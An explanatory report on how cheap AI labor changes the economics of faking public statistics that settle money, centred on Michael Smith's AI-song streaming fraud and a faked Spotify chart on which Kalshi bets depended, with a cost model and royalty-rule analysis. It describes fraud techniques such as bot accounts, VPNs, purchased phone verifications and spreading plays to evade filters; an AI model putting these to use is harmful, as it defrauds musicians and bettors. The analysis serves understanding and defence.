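# How cheap AI labor affects the manipulation of public statistics that settle money or decisions

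## Why public numbers are faked and what AI changes about the cost

A public statistic is a number that an organization publishes and anyone can look up: the plays of a song, the temperature at an airport, the share of survey respondents who back a party. Companies and governments have long used such numbers as information, and they also use them to settle payments and decisions. A streaming service divides royalties among songs according to their plays. A betting exchange pays out if a chart shows a particular song at number one. A party drops a candidate because of a poll. An agency writing a rule looks at how many public comments oppose it. *Settlement* is the moment when a published number triggers the payment or decision, and anyone who can change the number before then can change the outcome.

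Social scientists described the problem in the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, had estimated how much money people and firms would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as an argument for giving up direct controls on credit in 1971. It broke down within a couple of years, as Goodhart's memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) recounts. Other rich countries had similar trouble, and the measure of money that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had picked as its indicator. Goodhart made this into a joking footnote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography traces the first mention to the paper *Problems of Monetary Management*. *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's short account of the episode, gives the wording as "any observed statistical regularity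 will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Most people know the law in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The relationship Goodhart described broke down without anyone lying, as banks competed harder for deposits under the new rules. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programs, also considered deliberate corruption. Campbell's law, from the mid-1970s, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His best example was Chicago, where the vote had elaborate safeguards, while the census had only a few that were easy to evade. People in the region still trusted the census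 and doubted the vote count. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had depended on votes for decades, whereas until recently hardly anyone had based a political decision on the census. He also expected that once officials judged local services by opinion surveys, there would be campaigns to coach respondents and efforts "comparable to ballot-box stuffing".

### Bets on published numbers

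Event contracts tie money to numbers whose publishers may never have planned for it. An *event contract* is a tradable bet that pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens. A price of 40 cents means, roughly, that traders put the chance at 40%. The *resolution source* is the published number or page that decides whether the contract pays. It may come from a weather station or a music chart whose operators may have no stake in the bet and no budget for defending the number. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, oversees exchanges that list these contracts. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency proposed adding them to the legal definition of a swap, a class of derivative.

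People profit dishonestly from such numbers in four ways, which call for different defenses. They can fake the activity being counted, so that the counter works correctly on false input. Michael Smith, for instance, collected royalties on AI-generated songs played by *bot accounts*, which software operates but the platform counts as people. They can alter the record rather than the activity, say by editing the database entry or web page that serves as the resolution source. They can influence the event itself. Someone who has bet on whether a speaker will say a certain word, for example, can ask the speaker to say it. In September 2026 the CFTC warned exchanges that bets on what a person says, whom they meet or what they attend carry heightened manipulation risks, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. Finally, people can trade on inside knowledge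 of a number that is accurate but not yet public.

The four cases need separate labels because a suspicious payout looks much the same from outside in all of them. When someone manipulated a Spotify chart that bets depended on, the exchange saw only a surprising number. Cheap AI labor mostly affects faked activity because the work grows with the number of fakes, whereas an insider needs only one fact and a person who alters a record may need only one password.

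### When faking pays

For faked activity the economics fit in one line. Faking pays when

q × G > F + c × N + L

G is the gain if the false number settles the matter, and q is the chance that the number still stands at settlement, since the operator of the count may remove the fakes first. F is the fixed cost of setting up the scheme, and N is the number of fake units it needs. The *unit cost of faking*, c, is the cost of getting the operator to count one false play, vote, answer or comment. Rejected attempts still cost money, so a stricter filter raises c. L is the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size.

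Suppose a trader holds 20,000 event contracts that pay $1 each if a certain app tops a weekly download chart and nothing otherwise. The app is 10,000 downloads short. The trader puts the chance that fake downloads survive until settlement at one half, so the expected gain, q × G, is $10,000. Setup costs $2,000 and the expected penalty is $1,000. Each fake download costs $1, with 30 cents for a verified account and a network address and 70 cents for a person to install the app and act like a customer. The total cost is $13,000, so the trader would expect to lose $3,000.

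If software does the person's work for 10 cents, the unit cost drops to 40 cents and the total to $7,000, which leaves an expected profit of $3,000. Suppose the chart's operator responds by delaying publication for a few days and catching more of the fakes, so that q falls to a quarter. Then q × G is only $5,000, and the scheme loses money again even though the price of AI hasn't changed.

Real schemes are more complicated, partly because the terms affect one another. Ten thousand extra downloads in a day look more suspicious than one thousand, so a larger N usually means a smaller q. The gain also depends on the kind of settlement. Under *pro-rata royalties*, which divide one pool of money among songs by their share of all plays, each fake play earns a tiny amount, so a faker's profit depends on the margin per play. With a bet, a trader needs the same number of fakes whether they hold a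 hundred contracts or a hundred thousand, and G is limited by how many other people will take the opposite side. A chart that nobody would have paid to fake for its own sake can therefore become worth faking the week an exchange lists contracts on it.

Regulators can act on L even when they can't trace the fakes to anyone, because someone has to receive the profit. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that a CFTC rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. The regulator may not use its powers aggressively, however. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, accuses it of being friendly to the industry and of misapplying the Commodity Exchange Act, the statute it enforces.

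### The parts of the cost

A fake unit needs an account, plus a device and network address to run it from. A review, comment or survey answer also needs content. The account has to behave plausibly enough to get past the filters, and somebody has to plan the operation. AI affects some of these parts much more than others.

The best price data is for fake accounts. Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone number and ask the user to type it in. Vendors run farms of thousands of SIM cards, the chips that tie a phone to a number, and sell the codes. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices daily across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*. The averages below, for the year to July 2025, come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of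 online platforms*.

| Country | One verification | Platform, worldwide | One verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

Phone numbers from Japan and Australia are expensive because SIM cards cost more there and buyers must show photo ID. AI doesn't cause that difference, and language models can't supply SIM cards. Laws can change the price or cut off supply. Britain outlawed SIM farms in April 2025. By that September, vendors had suspended Russian numbers after Russia banned registration by third parties, but they still sold numbers from other countries.

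These prices cover one text-message code, and a working account costs more because verification can fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. Suppose both charged 8 cents per attempt, the index's worldwide average for Meta (Facebook's owner), and gave no refunds. A usable account would cost about 38 cents from the first and under 9 cents from the second. Much of the gap comes from the kind of SIM. Platforms have learned to recognize and block many virtual numbers, while a physical card from an ordinary carrier looks like any customer's. Accounts that already carry some trust cost far more. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes one shop that asks $30 to $70 for an account on Amazon's cloud service and another that sells Google Ads accounts for £5 to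 €300.

Devices and network addresses follow the same pattern. Some platforms ban an address after a failed registration, so vendors route their traffic through mobile networks to disguise its origin. This requires hardware and a data connection. An *AI agent*, a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by operating software such as a browser, needs an address just as a simple script does.

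AI has changed the cost of content most. A 2022 study co-written by one of the Cambridge researchers found that about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical social media post. A view therefore cost about a hundredth of a cent and a comment 5 cents, roughly 450 times as much. Comments need text and views don't, but that can't explain the whole gap, since comments also expose the accounts that post them. A language model can write comments for almost nothing and make each one different. It does little for anyone faking plain views or plays, which were already almost free. AI-generated pictures have also become harder to recognize. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, American adults recognized images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, barely better than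 guessing. That result applies to human judges, while a platform's filters can also use account data.

How hard it is to fake behavior depends largely on what the operator checks. A short script can loop a song all night, but it can't hold a conversation or answer an unexpected survey question in character. Until recently, a faker who needed that had to hire people. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the University of Cambridge study, said that generative AI lets bots adapt their messages to seem more human and to fit the accounts they are talking to. The university cites a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to run automated conversations. AI still can't give a new account a history, so if a site counts votes only from accounts at least a year old, a faker has to wait a year before using a new one.

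Planning belongs mostly in F. Someone has to read the rules of the count, work out how many fakes it will take, write the software and notice when the filters change. AI agents can do a good part of this, and a person with no programming skill could now attempt schemes that used to require a programmer. But the agents can't yet reliably replace skilled staff. Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks in November 2026, and none met the standard it sets for employees, though a faker may accept lower-quality work.

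### How fast the AI part gets cheaper

The best measure of the trend, from the same research group, is Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), which tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Roodman's longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), dates the 13-fold rate from 2023, and coarser evidence suggests it goes back to late 2021.

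How fast the price falls varies widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold for another. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance drops 75-fold a year when that level is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The slower rate probably applies better to faking, because a believable product review or survey answer does not require the newest model. Exam scores are also an imperfect guide to the cost of a finished fake, which includes failed attempts and the time someone spends supervising the scheme.

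Even the full 13-fold fall would only cut the unit cost in the invented download scheme from 40 cents to about 31. The software's share of each fake would drop from 10 cents to under 1 cent, but the account and the address would still cost 30 cents. Replacing the hired person saved $6,000 over the whole scheme, while the next year's cheaper AI would save about $900. The biggest saving comes when software first does work that needed a person. After that, the faker is mostly paying for phone numbers and addresses.

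Phone verifications could become the bottleneck. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates an upper bound of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models, whereas SIM farms stock millions of verifications for the United States and Britain. Prices for fake accounts already seem to respond to demand. University of Cambridge researchers found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, these prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where users can see which country a number comes from. They found no such link on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can be used in another. If cheap AI labor sends more buyers to SIM farms, prices would probably rise first for accounts that have to come from a particular country.

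## AI-generated songs played by bot accounts

Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, collected more than $8 million in royalties between 2017 and 2024 on songs that hardly anyone heard. Bot accounts played them billions of times on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. Smith pleaded guilty on March 19, 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and Judge John Koeltl sentenced him on October 6 to 18 months in prison. Most of the public detail comes from the indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024). Because Smith admitted only the conspiracy count, some of the finer detail in it is still the prosecutors' account.

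The AI that Smith started using in 2018 was a commercial song generator, not a superintelligence. In the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on his sentence, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison For Super Intelligence-Assisted* (2026), U.S. Attorney Jamie McDonald accused him of exploiting "super intelligence technology". An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to use that term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). When Smith pleaded guilty in March, Jay Clayton, then the U.S. Attorney, still spoke of "artificial intelligence", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m using hundreds of thousands of AI*.

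### How the scheme earned money

Streaming services mostly pay royalties pro rata, dividing a percentage of their revenue among the owners of recordings by share of plays. Songwriters and publishers have separate pools, which collecting societies divide the same way. One such society is the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that handles the American royalties for reproducing a song, as opposed to performing it. A fake play adds almost nothing to a pool but takes a share of it, so every real play earns slightly less.

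To create fake listeners, Smith bought thousands of email addresses and opened accounts under invented names. Entering the details took a lot of typing, so Smith paid people in the United States and abroad to do it. "Make up names and addresses", Smith told one of them in May 2017, adding that everyone should be over 18. Most of the accounts were on family plans, which cost the least per user. A Manhattan financial firm supplied debit cards for dozens of fictitious employees, so that the accounts seemed to have different payers. Smith ran the accounts in browser tabs on rented cloud computers, used virtual private networks to hide their common origin, and kept the music playing with macros (short scripts that repeat a task).

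On October 20, 2017, Smith estimated the income in an email to himself. He had 52 cloud accounts with 20 bot accounts each, or 1,040 bot accounts in all. Each could play about 636 songs a day, one every two and a quarter minutes around the clock, for a total of 661,440 plays a day. At an average of half a cent per play, they would earn $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year.

Each bot account would therefore bring in about $95 a month. Spotify's American family plan cost $14.99 a month at the time and covered six people, so an account cost about $2.50 a month. Even before Smith had any AI-generated songs, fake plays brought in many times what they cost, including the cloud computers and typists. Music Business Worldwide places the 661,440 plays "at the peak" of the operation, but the email was written a year before the scheme's first AI music.

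### Why Smith needed so many songs

Smith needed many songs to spread the fake plays across. In May 2019 he explained to a partner, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down." With 100 songs, 661,440 plays a day would give each song about 6,600, which would stand out for an unknown musician whom nobody searches for or follows. With 200,000 songs, each would get about three plays a day, like a vast number of other obscure songs on streaming services.

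(The prosecutors exaggerate how well this works. They wrote that a billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs would mean only "a couple of" plays per song, when it would mean tens of thousands. The spreading helped because those plays also stretched over years.)

Royalties don't require any particular song to do well, so Smith could make all the songs look unpopular. But someone who wants to move a chart has to concentrate the plays on one song, as happened with Malcolm Todd's "Earrings". *Spotify's streaming fraud issue runs so deep that Kalshi traders are profiting* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that Spotify removed over half a million suspect plays from that song.

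Smith first tried to find enough music made by people. His bots played a music publicist's catalog, and he later offered other musicians fake plays for a fee or a share of their royalties, but neither approach brought in nearly enough songs. In 2018 Smith began working with the chief executive of an AI music company and a promoter, both unnamed in the indictment, and in October the bots began playing AI-generated tracks. The promoter wrote "We've proved the model works" after the first few hundred thousand plays.

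Under a February 2019 contract, the company would deliver between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month, which Smith would own. The company would get $2,000 a month or 15% of the income from the songs, whichever was more. At the minimum payment, a song cost between 20 cents and $2. The chief executive said of the product, "this is not 'music,' it's 'instant music'". The files arrived with random strings of letters and digits for names. Smith gave the songs randomly generated titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and artist names, such as Calm Baseball and Camel Edible.

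The songs were AI-generated, but the macros that played them could be simple because the streaming services only checked that an account was playing music. Hired typists opened the accounts, which was the part of the work that needed people. An AI agent could now fill in the sign-up forms and make each account's listening look more natural by adding pauses and changes of taste. The indictment contains no sign that Smith's bots did anything this elaborate.

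### How the figures fit together

Reports on the case give numbers of very different sizes. They are easier to compare when converted into plays per day, and then into the number of accounts needed at the 2017 rate of 636 plays per account per day.

| Figure | Plays per day | Accounts needed at 636 plays a day |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's email of October 2017 | 661,440 | 1,040 |
| Smith's claim of 4 billion plays from 2019 to February 2024 | about 2.1 million | about 3,400 |
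| 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023 | about 2.7 million | about 4,200 |
| 10,000 accounts, all playing nonstop | 6.4 million | 10,000 |

Smith's active accounts peaked at 10,000, and they can't all have played around the clock for long. At half a cent per play, that would have earned $11.6 million a year, about as much as Smith claimed over five years. The 10,000 figure is still believable, because Smith moved $1.3 million of the proceeds into debit cards between 2020 and 2023, or about $27,000 a month. If each account cost $2.50 to $3 a month, that would pay for 9,000 to 11,000 accounts.

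WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports the 80.9 million plays without naming a service. *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026), from the small site Novaknown, attributes the figure to the Justice Department and says it covers only family plans on YouTube Music in April 2023. If that's right, Smith had as many plays on that service alone as over 4,000 accounts would produce, and his total across all four services was higher that month.

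The figures for Smith's royalties are harder to reconcile. In February 2024 Smith boasted of $12 million in royalties since 2019, which works out at 0.3 cents per play rather than the half cent in the 2017 email. The indictment puts the sum at more than $10 million. In the plea agreement Smith agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, the same figure The Music Network gives. None of these documents explains the differences. Smith may have exaggerated, and prosecutors often settle for an amount they can prove. The partners' cut may also explain part of the difference, though this is only a guess. In June 2019 the chief executive and the promoter were each getting 10% of the proceeds, and $10 million less 20% is $8 million.

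### Six years of warnings

In March 2018, a company that distributes independent musicians' recordings to streaming services told Smith that a song fit the usual pattern of abuse. Smith asked the company to release it anyway. In October 2018, after several services reported abuse, the company said it would take down everything Smith had released. Smith replied, "There is absolutely no fraud going on whatsoever!"

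Novaknown argues that this second warning taught Smith how to avoid the next one, since in the same month Smith asked the partners for "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". Prosecutors date that email to October 4 but the distributor's warning only to October, so the email may have come first. The March warning did come before the email, and by December Smith was writing openly about getting around "the anti fraud policies these guys are all using now".

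A streaming service also caught Smith. In March 2019 it told another distributor that it believed Smith had faked plays, and Smith's angry reply shows that the service had removed music and withheld money. Smith was defending "my two albums", which suggests that the service had acted against the records under Smith's own name, but the AI songs were released under thousands of other names. In June, Smith told the partners that the scheme was earning about $110,000 a month and asked for another 10,000 songs to "spread this out more".

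The scheme seems to have continued uninterrupted until the spring of 2023, when the MLC stopped paying Smith and confronted him about how one person could write so much music so quickly. Smith's representatives answered that "Mike is the 'human' author" and demanded proof of manipulation. Spreading plays over many songs had protected Smith from the streaming services' filters, because it hides the plays from anyone who looks at songs one at a time. But the royalties still had to reach him, and the MLC, which adds up everything it owes each songwriter, noticed the implausibly long list of works.

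In its statement after the guilty plea, the MLC took credit for having "identified the fraud early". This is true of its own payments, but the first distributor's warning came five years earlier. The MLC could also stop only its own share of the royalties. Streaming services pay the royalties on recordings to the artist through distributors, and Novaknown reports that the services kept paying until Smith's arrest in September 2024. Smith had dealt with at least three distributors. In March 2023, the month the MLC halted its payments, Smith was assuring one of them that there would be no fake plays.

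The services also had less reason to act quickly than a bank that loses its own money to a thief. They owe rights holders a percentage of revenue regardless of which songs are played, so the fake plays took money from other musicians but cost the services little. Smith's accounts were even paying subscribers. The services weren't indifferent, though, because record labels press them hard about fraud.

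### Who lost, and what the sentence changes

Smith's lawyers called the losses "a drop in an ocean", and for any single musician they had a point. Luminate's *Global Music Audio Streams Cross One Trillion Mark in First Three Months* (2023) reported a trillion audio plays worldwide in the first quarter of 2023, or about 333 billion a month. Smith's 80.9 million monthly plays would be about one in 4,100. If all those plays were paid from one royalty pool, an artist due $10,000 for the month would have lost about $2.40. Pro-rata division spreads the losses so thinly that each victim has little reason to investigate.

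Smith stood out in a smaller pool, YouTube Music family plans. Novaknown reports that he had 80.9 million plays there in April 2023, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's entire catalog. Anyone who sorted those plays by the person paid should have easily found an unknown musician with nearly nine times Swift's total.

Koeltl rejected the argument about small losses and told the court that the victims were the artists. But the 18-month sentence was well below the 46 to 57 months that Complex had reported as the expected range after the plea. Prosecutors had asked for about four years, according to Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, had complained to the court of a "perceived lack of a legal risk" in faking plays. The deterrent is mostly the prison term, because the forfeiture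 only takes back the gain, if Smith can pay it (Smith spoke of working in audio production after prison to earn the money). This was the first such conviction in the United States, and other fakers may reasonably think they are unlikely to be charged.

### The Danish case

A Danish court had already imprisoned a man for streaming fraud in March 2024, in a scheme that needed no AI. The 53-year-old from East Jutland had uploaded 689 tracks to Spotify, Apple Music and the Danish service YouSee Musik. Prosecutors said that 244 of them got 5.5 million plays in one week, as Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud leads to prison sentence for Danish man in case called* reports. He took in about 2 million kroner, or $290,000. The court also found him guilty of copyright infringement because some of the tracks were other people's recordings that he had altered. It sentenced him to 18 months, and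 an appeal court raised this to 24 in February 2025 after finding more extensive fraud.

In that one week the Danish bots played more songs than Smith's 1,040 accounts could play in a week in 2017, which was about 4.6 million. Anyone with a script can produce that many plays, but the Dane was much worse than Smith at hiding them. Hypebot's *In 1 week this bot farm generated 5.5m fake streams* (2024) reports that he had 69 accounts and that 20 of them produced most of the plays. Even if those 20 produced only half, each averaged a song every four or five seconds, day and night. Each track averaged over 22,000 plays that week.

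Smith had many more accounts and, thanks to the song generator, many more songs, and he took in about 28 times as much money over seven years. Part of the difference came from his persistence, but AI also seems to have let him run the old fraud at a large scale for longer before anyone stopped it.

### What AI songs do on Deezer now

Songs like Smith's are now very easy to get. The French streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. At the maximum rate in Smith's contract, that many songs would have taken about nine months to supply. Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations.

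AI-generated songs get only 1–3% of plays on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. If AI songs get 2% of plays and 85% of those are fake, then fake plays of AI songs make up 1.7% of all plays on Deezer, and genuine ones make up 0.3%. The true split may be less extreme, because the two figures come from different years and 85% is an upper figure. The split also depends on Deezer's own judgment of which plays are fake, so plays by bots it fails to detect are counted as genuine.

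Deezer's 85% is the share of AI-song plays that are fake. It does not show that most streaming fraud now uses AI songs, because the share of fake plays that go to AI songs could be quite different. Bots can play human-made music just as well, as the Danish case showed.

### Changing how royalties are paid

If songs cost almost nothing to make, someone faking streams is limited only by the need for accounts and by the payment rules. The industry has mainly tried to change the payment rules.

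Since 2024 Spotify has paid recording royalties only for songs with at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. This only loosely limits how thinly a faker can spread plays. Smith's 2017 setup could produce 241 million plays a year, enough to get 241,000 songs to the threshold, and a faker who knows the threshold can aim slightly above it. The rule also takes money from honest musicians. A song just below 1,000 plays loses only about $3 a year at Smith's average rate, but a musician with 200 such songs loses around $600, and the money goes to people with bigger audiences. The threshold also gives small acts a new reason to buy the last hundred plays they need.

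In the same year, Spotify began charging labels and distributors for songs whose plays it finds to be almost all artificial. The charge is about €10 per song per month, and Smith's method is especially vulnerable to it because each song earned so little. If the 4 billion plays he claimed were spread over 200,000 songs, each song earned about $1 a month. A charge of roughly $11 would cancel the profit if Spotify caught one song in eleven each month. Distributors, who used to earn a commission on fake plays, now also have a reason to check their customers before Spotify does.

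Musicians don't control who plays their songs. A promoter may use bots without telling the client, a rival may use them out of malice, and bots may play real songs to look like normal listeners. A distributor that passes on the charge or drops the musician may therefore punish an innocent person, and a musician accused of fake plays can rarely prove where they came from. Smith made this complaint dishonestly in 2019, in a letter much like one an honest musician would have written.

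A more thorough change would be to divide royalties user by user, so that each subscriber's money goes only to the artists that subscriber played. The streaming service SoundCloud has paid some artists this way since 2021. Suppose a service has 100 accounts that each pay $10 a month, of which $7 goes to royalties. In a month, 60 casual listeners play a folk band 200 times each, 39 heavy listeners play a pop singer 1,000 times each, and one bot account plays a faker's songs 19,000 times, about as many as one of Smith's accounts could.

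| Who gets paid | Accounts | Plays | Pro-rata | User by user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk band | 60 | 12,000 | $120 | $420 |
| Pop singer | 39 | 39,000 | $390 | $273 |
| Faker | 1 | 19,000 | $190 | $7 |

The faker turns a $10 subscription into $190 under pro-rata division, where every play is worth one cent. User-by-user division returns at most the $7 the account put in, so the faker would lose $3 a month no matter how many songs the bot played, and Smith's business would have been impossible.

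The table also shows why many people in the industry object. The folk band gets most of its extra $300 because its fans listen less than the pop singer's, which has nothing to do with fraud. Each play by a fan of the band is therefore worth 3.5 cents, compared with 0.7 cents for a fan of the singer. Some find this fair, since each fan pays the same subscription. Others think a thousand plays should earn more than two hundred plays, and an artist with devoted fans who listen all day would lose a lot of money. A service also can't switch on its own, because its contracts with record labels specify how the money is divided.

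User-by-user division is vulnerable to fakers who use accounts they don't pay for. A thief who takes over a forgotten but still paid-up account could collect its whole $7 with a single play a month, and filters that look for excessive listening wouldn't catch it. Stolen passwords would become more valuable, and a faker's profit would depend more on the price of a real person's account than on the number of songs a bot can play.

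A service can get part of the benefit by keeping pro-rata division but capping the plays that count per account. With a cap of 1,000 plays a month in the example, the faker would get $13.46 instead of $190. That is still a profit on a $10 subscription, and a larger one on a family plan, but the faker would need many more bot accounts to earn as much, with an email address and a payment card for each.

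## A Spotify chart altered while bets depended on it

Dividing royalties more fairly would do little to protect a music chart. At the end of June 2026, someone faked about half a million plays of "Earrings", a song by singer-songwriter Malcolm Todd, and the song reached number one on Spotify's US chart for a day. Spotify withheld the royalties, but people who had bet on Todd still collected their winnings.

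### What the bet required

The bets were on Kalshi, a CFTC-regulated exchange for event contracts. According to Robinhood's page *Who will have a #1 song on Spotify USA in June*, a contract on an artist paid $1 if that artist had the top song on Spotify's daily US chart on any day that month. Several artists could therefore win, and by late June Ella Langley, Olivia Rodrigo and Michael Jackson already had.

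Under the bet's terms, a faker could choose any of 30 daily charts and had to win only one. Many news reports, including Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity on prediction market*, wrongly described the bet as one on the most-streamed song of the month, which would have been much harder to fake. "Earrings" was getting roughly 750,000 plays a day before the surge, or over 22 million a month, so half a million fake plays would have added about 2% to its monthly total.

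"Earrings" came out on a 2024 mixtape, became popular again on TikTok, and was sent to American pop radio as a single in April 2026. It had been in the top five for weeks without reaching first place. Contracts on Todd once cost 27 cents, but with the month almost over, traders put the chance at about 2.5%, according to The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026). At those odds, a winning contract paid 40 times its cost.

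### June 26 to July 3

Caleb Davies, a Minneapolis trader who has won an estimated $1.2 million on prediction markets, raised the alarm, as Bland (2026) reports in *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams*. Most of the day-by-day detail comes from Davies's own account, *'The Whistleblower' Explains* (2026). New music usually comes out on Fridays, so the chart rarely changes much after the last Friday of the month, which was June 26. Davies regularly bet large sums at that point against artists who seemed to have no chance left, for a small but almost certain profit.

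On Saturday, June 27, two songs Davies had bet against rose sharply, Olivia Dean's "Man I Need" and Drake's "Janice STFU", although songs usually get fewer plays on Saturdays. Spotify publishes each day's figures the next day. Davies noticed the rise in Dean's plays on Sunday evening but dismissed it because it seemed implausible. After waking up, he looked more closely before the next chart came out and found that all the growth in both songs had come from the United States. No other song in the top 50 had a similar surge.

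He then looked for someone who stood to profit. Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, records its trades on a public blockchain, and one account there held over 100,000 contracts on Dean and over 20,000 on Drake. Four years earlier, someone with the same username had advertised a stream-boosting service on Reddit. Davies acknowledges this didn't prove who was faking plays.

The chart for Sunday came out on Monday, June 29. Of about 200 songs, 195 had lost plays, one was unchanged and four had gained. Those four were "Man I Need", "Janice STFU" and two new, smaller songs. Langley was still first. Davies reported his suspicions to Spotify and asked Kalshi not to pay out until someone had investigated. Robert DeNault, Kalshi's head of enforcement, promised to look into suspicious trading but wrote that "the main point of contention is with Polymarket, not Kalshi".

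Monday's chart, which came out on Tuesday, June 30, had "Earrings" in first place, up from fourth. Its plays had risen about 70% in a day, and the whole increase again came from the United States. Davies had not flagged this song. Polymarket had never offered a bet on Todd, so any winnings had to come from Kalshi. Davies wrote to DeNault again. Six hours later DeNault answered that "only Spotify can verify" whether the plays were real and that other people had suggested "some plausible reasons" why they might be. Kalshi paid out within minutes, and Davies lost the $4,500 he had bet against Todd.

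On Wednesday, July 1, Spotify removed 523,000 plays from the running total for "Earrings". Without them, the song would have been fourth on the chart for Monday, June 29. Some outlets reported that Spotify had corrected the chart too, but Davies says Spotify never revises a daily chart after publishing it, so "Earrings" is still number one for that day.

On Thursday evening, Semafor's *Prediction market fraud fears grow on suspicious wagers* (2026) reported that Spotify had asked Kalshi and Polymarket to take its logo off their sites. On Friday, July 3, a Kalshi spokesperson told Gil that the exchange was in touch with Spotify and "actively investigating this matter" (*Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets*, 2026).

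### How strong the statistical evidence was

In his most quoted claim, posted on X on July 1, Davies called the jump "a 11.24 sigma event, or a roughly 1 in 77 octillion chance". Sigma is the standard deviation, a measure of how much a number usually varies. If daily changes in plays follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance of a change at least 11.24 standard deviations above the average is indeed about 1 in 77 octillion (77 followed by 27 zeros).

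The arithmetic is right, but there is no reason to think that changes in plays follow a bell curve so far from the average. A popular video can double a song's audience overnight, so very large jumps happen much more often than the curve predicts. Under a distribution with more extreme values, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the chance of such a jump is about 1 in 6,800. The chart's 200 songs produce over 10,000 Sunday-to-Monday changes a year, so one or two jumps of this size would occur every year without any fraud.

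Nobody knows which curve is right. Davies's graph covers the Sunday-to-Monday changes for "Earrings" in 2026, and there were at most 25 of those before the surge, far too few to estimate the odds of something so rare. His figure shows that June 29 was an unusual Monday for "Earrings", but that doesn't answer the question Kalshi faced, because a viral video or an organized fan campaign would also make a Monday unusual.

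Where the growth came from is better evidence. A viral hit would normally gain some listeners in Canada or Britain too, while someone trying to move the US chart needs only American plays. Garbage Day's *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans* also found a jump of about half a million plays, almost all American, in data from Kworb, a site that tracks Spotify's figures. An appearance on American television could have had the same effect, but the newsletter found nothing in Todd's promotion or online following to explain the jump.

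The fall of 195 songs that Sunday makes the rises in Dean's and Drake's songs more suspicious. Davies had singled out those two songs before Sunday's figures appeared, so he was testing a prediction rather than searching for oddities afterward. If he had picked two of the 200 songs at random, the chance that both would be among the four that rose was about 1 in 3,300. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because a song that gains listeners on Saturday is more likely than others to gain them on Sunday. "Earrings" didn't rise that Sunday, but Kalshi already had a credible warning that someone was tampering with the chart when a third song made an even stranger jump.

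Spotify told reporters that it did not believe the plays came from genuine listeners, according to CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* (2026). This is stronger than the evidence above because Spotify can see which accounts played the song, though it hasn't explained publicly how it reached that conclusion.

### What the fake plays were worth

Royalties on 523,000 plays would be about $2,600 at half a cent each, the rate Michael Smith used in his 2017 estimate. Betting could pay far more. Davies reports that open interest in "Earrings", the value of outstanding bets, rose from $2,000 to over $70,000 in the days before the surge, but not for other artists who seemed unlikely to win. If one party held all of those contracts, the payout would be $70,000, and faking the plays would be profitable at any cost below about $134 per thousand.

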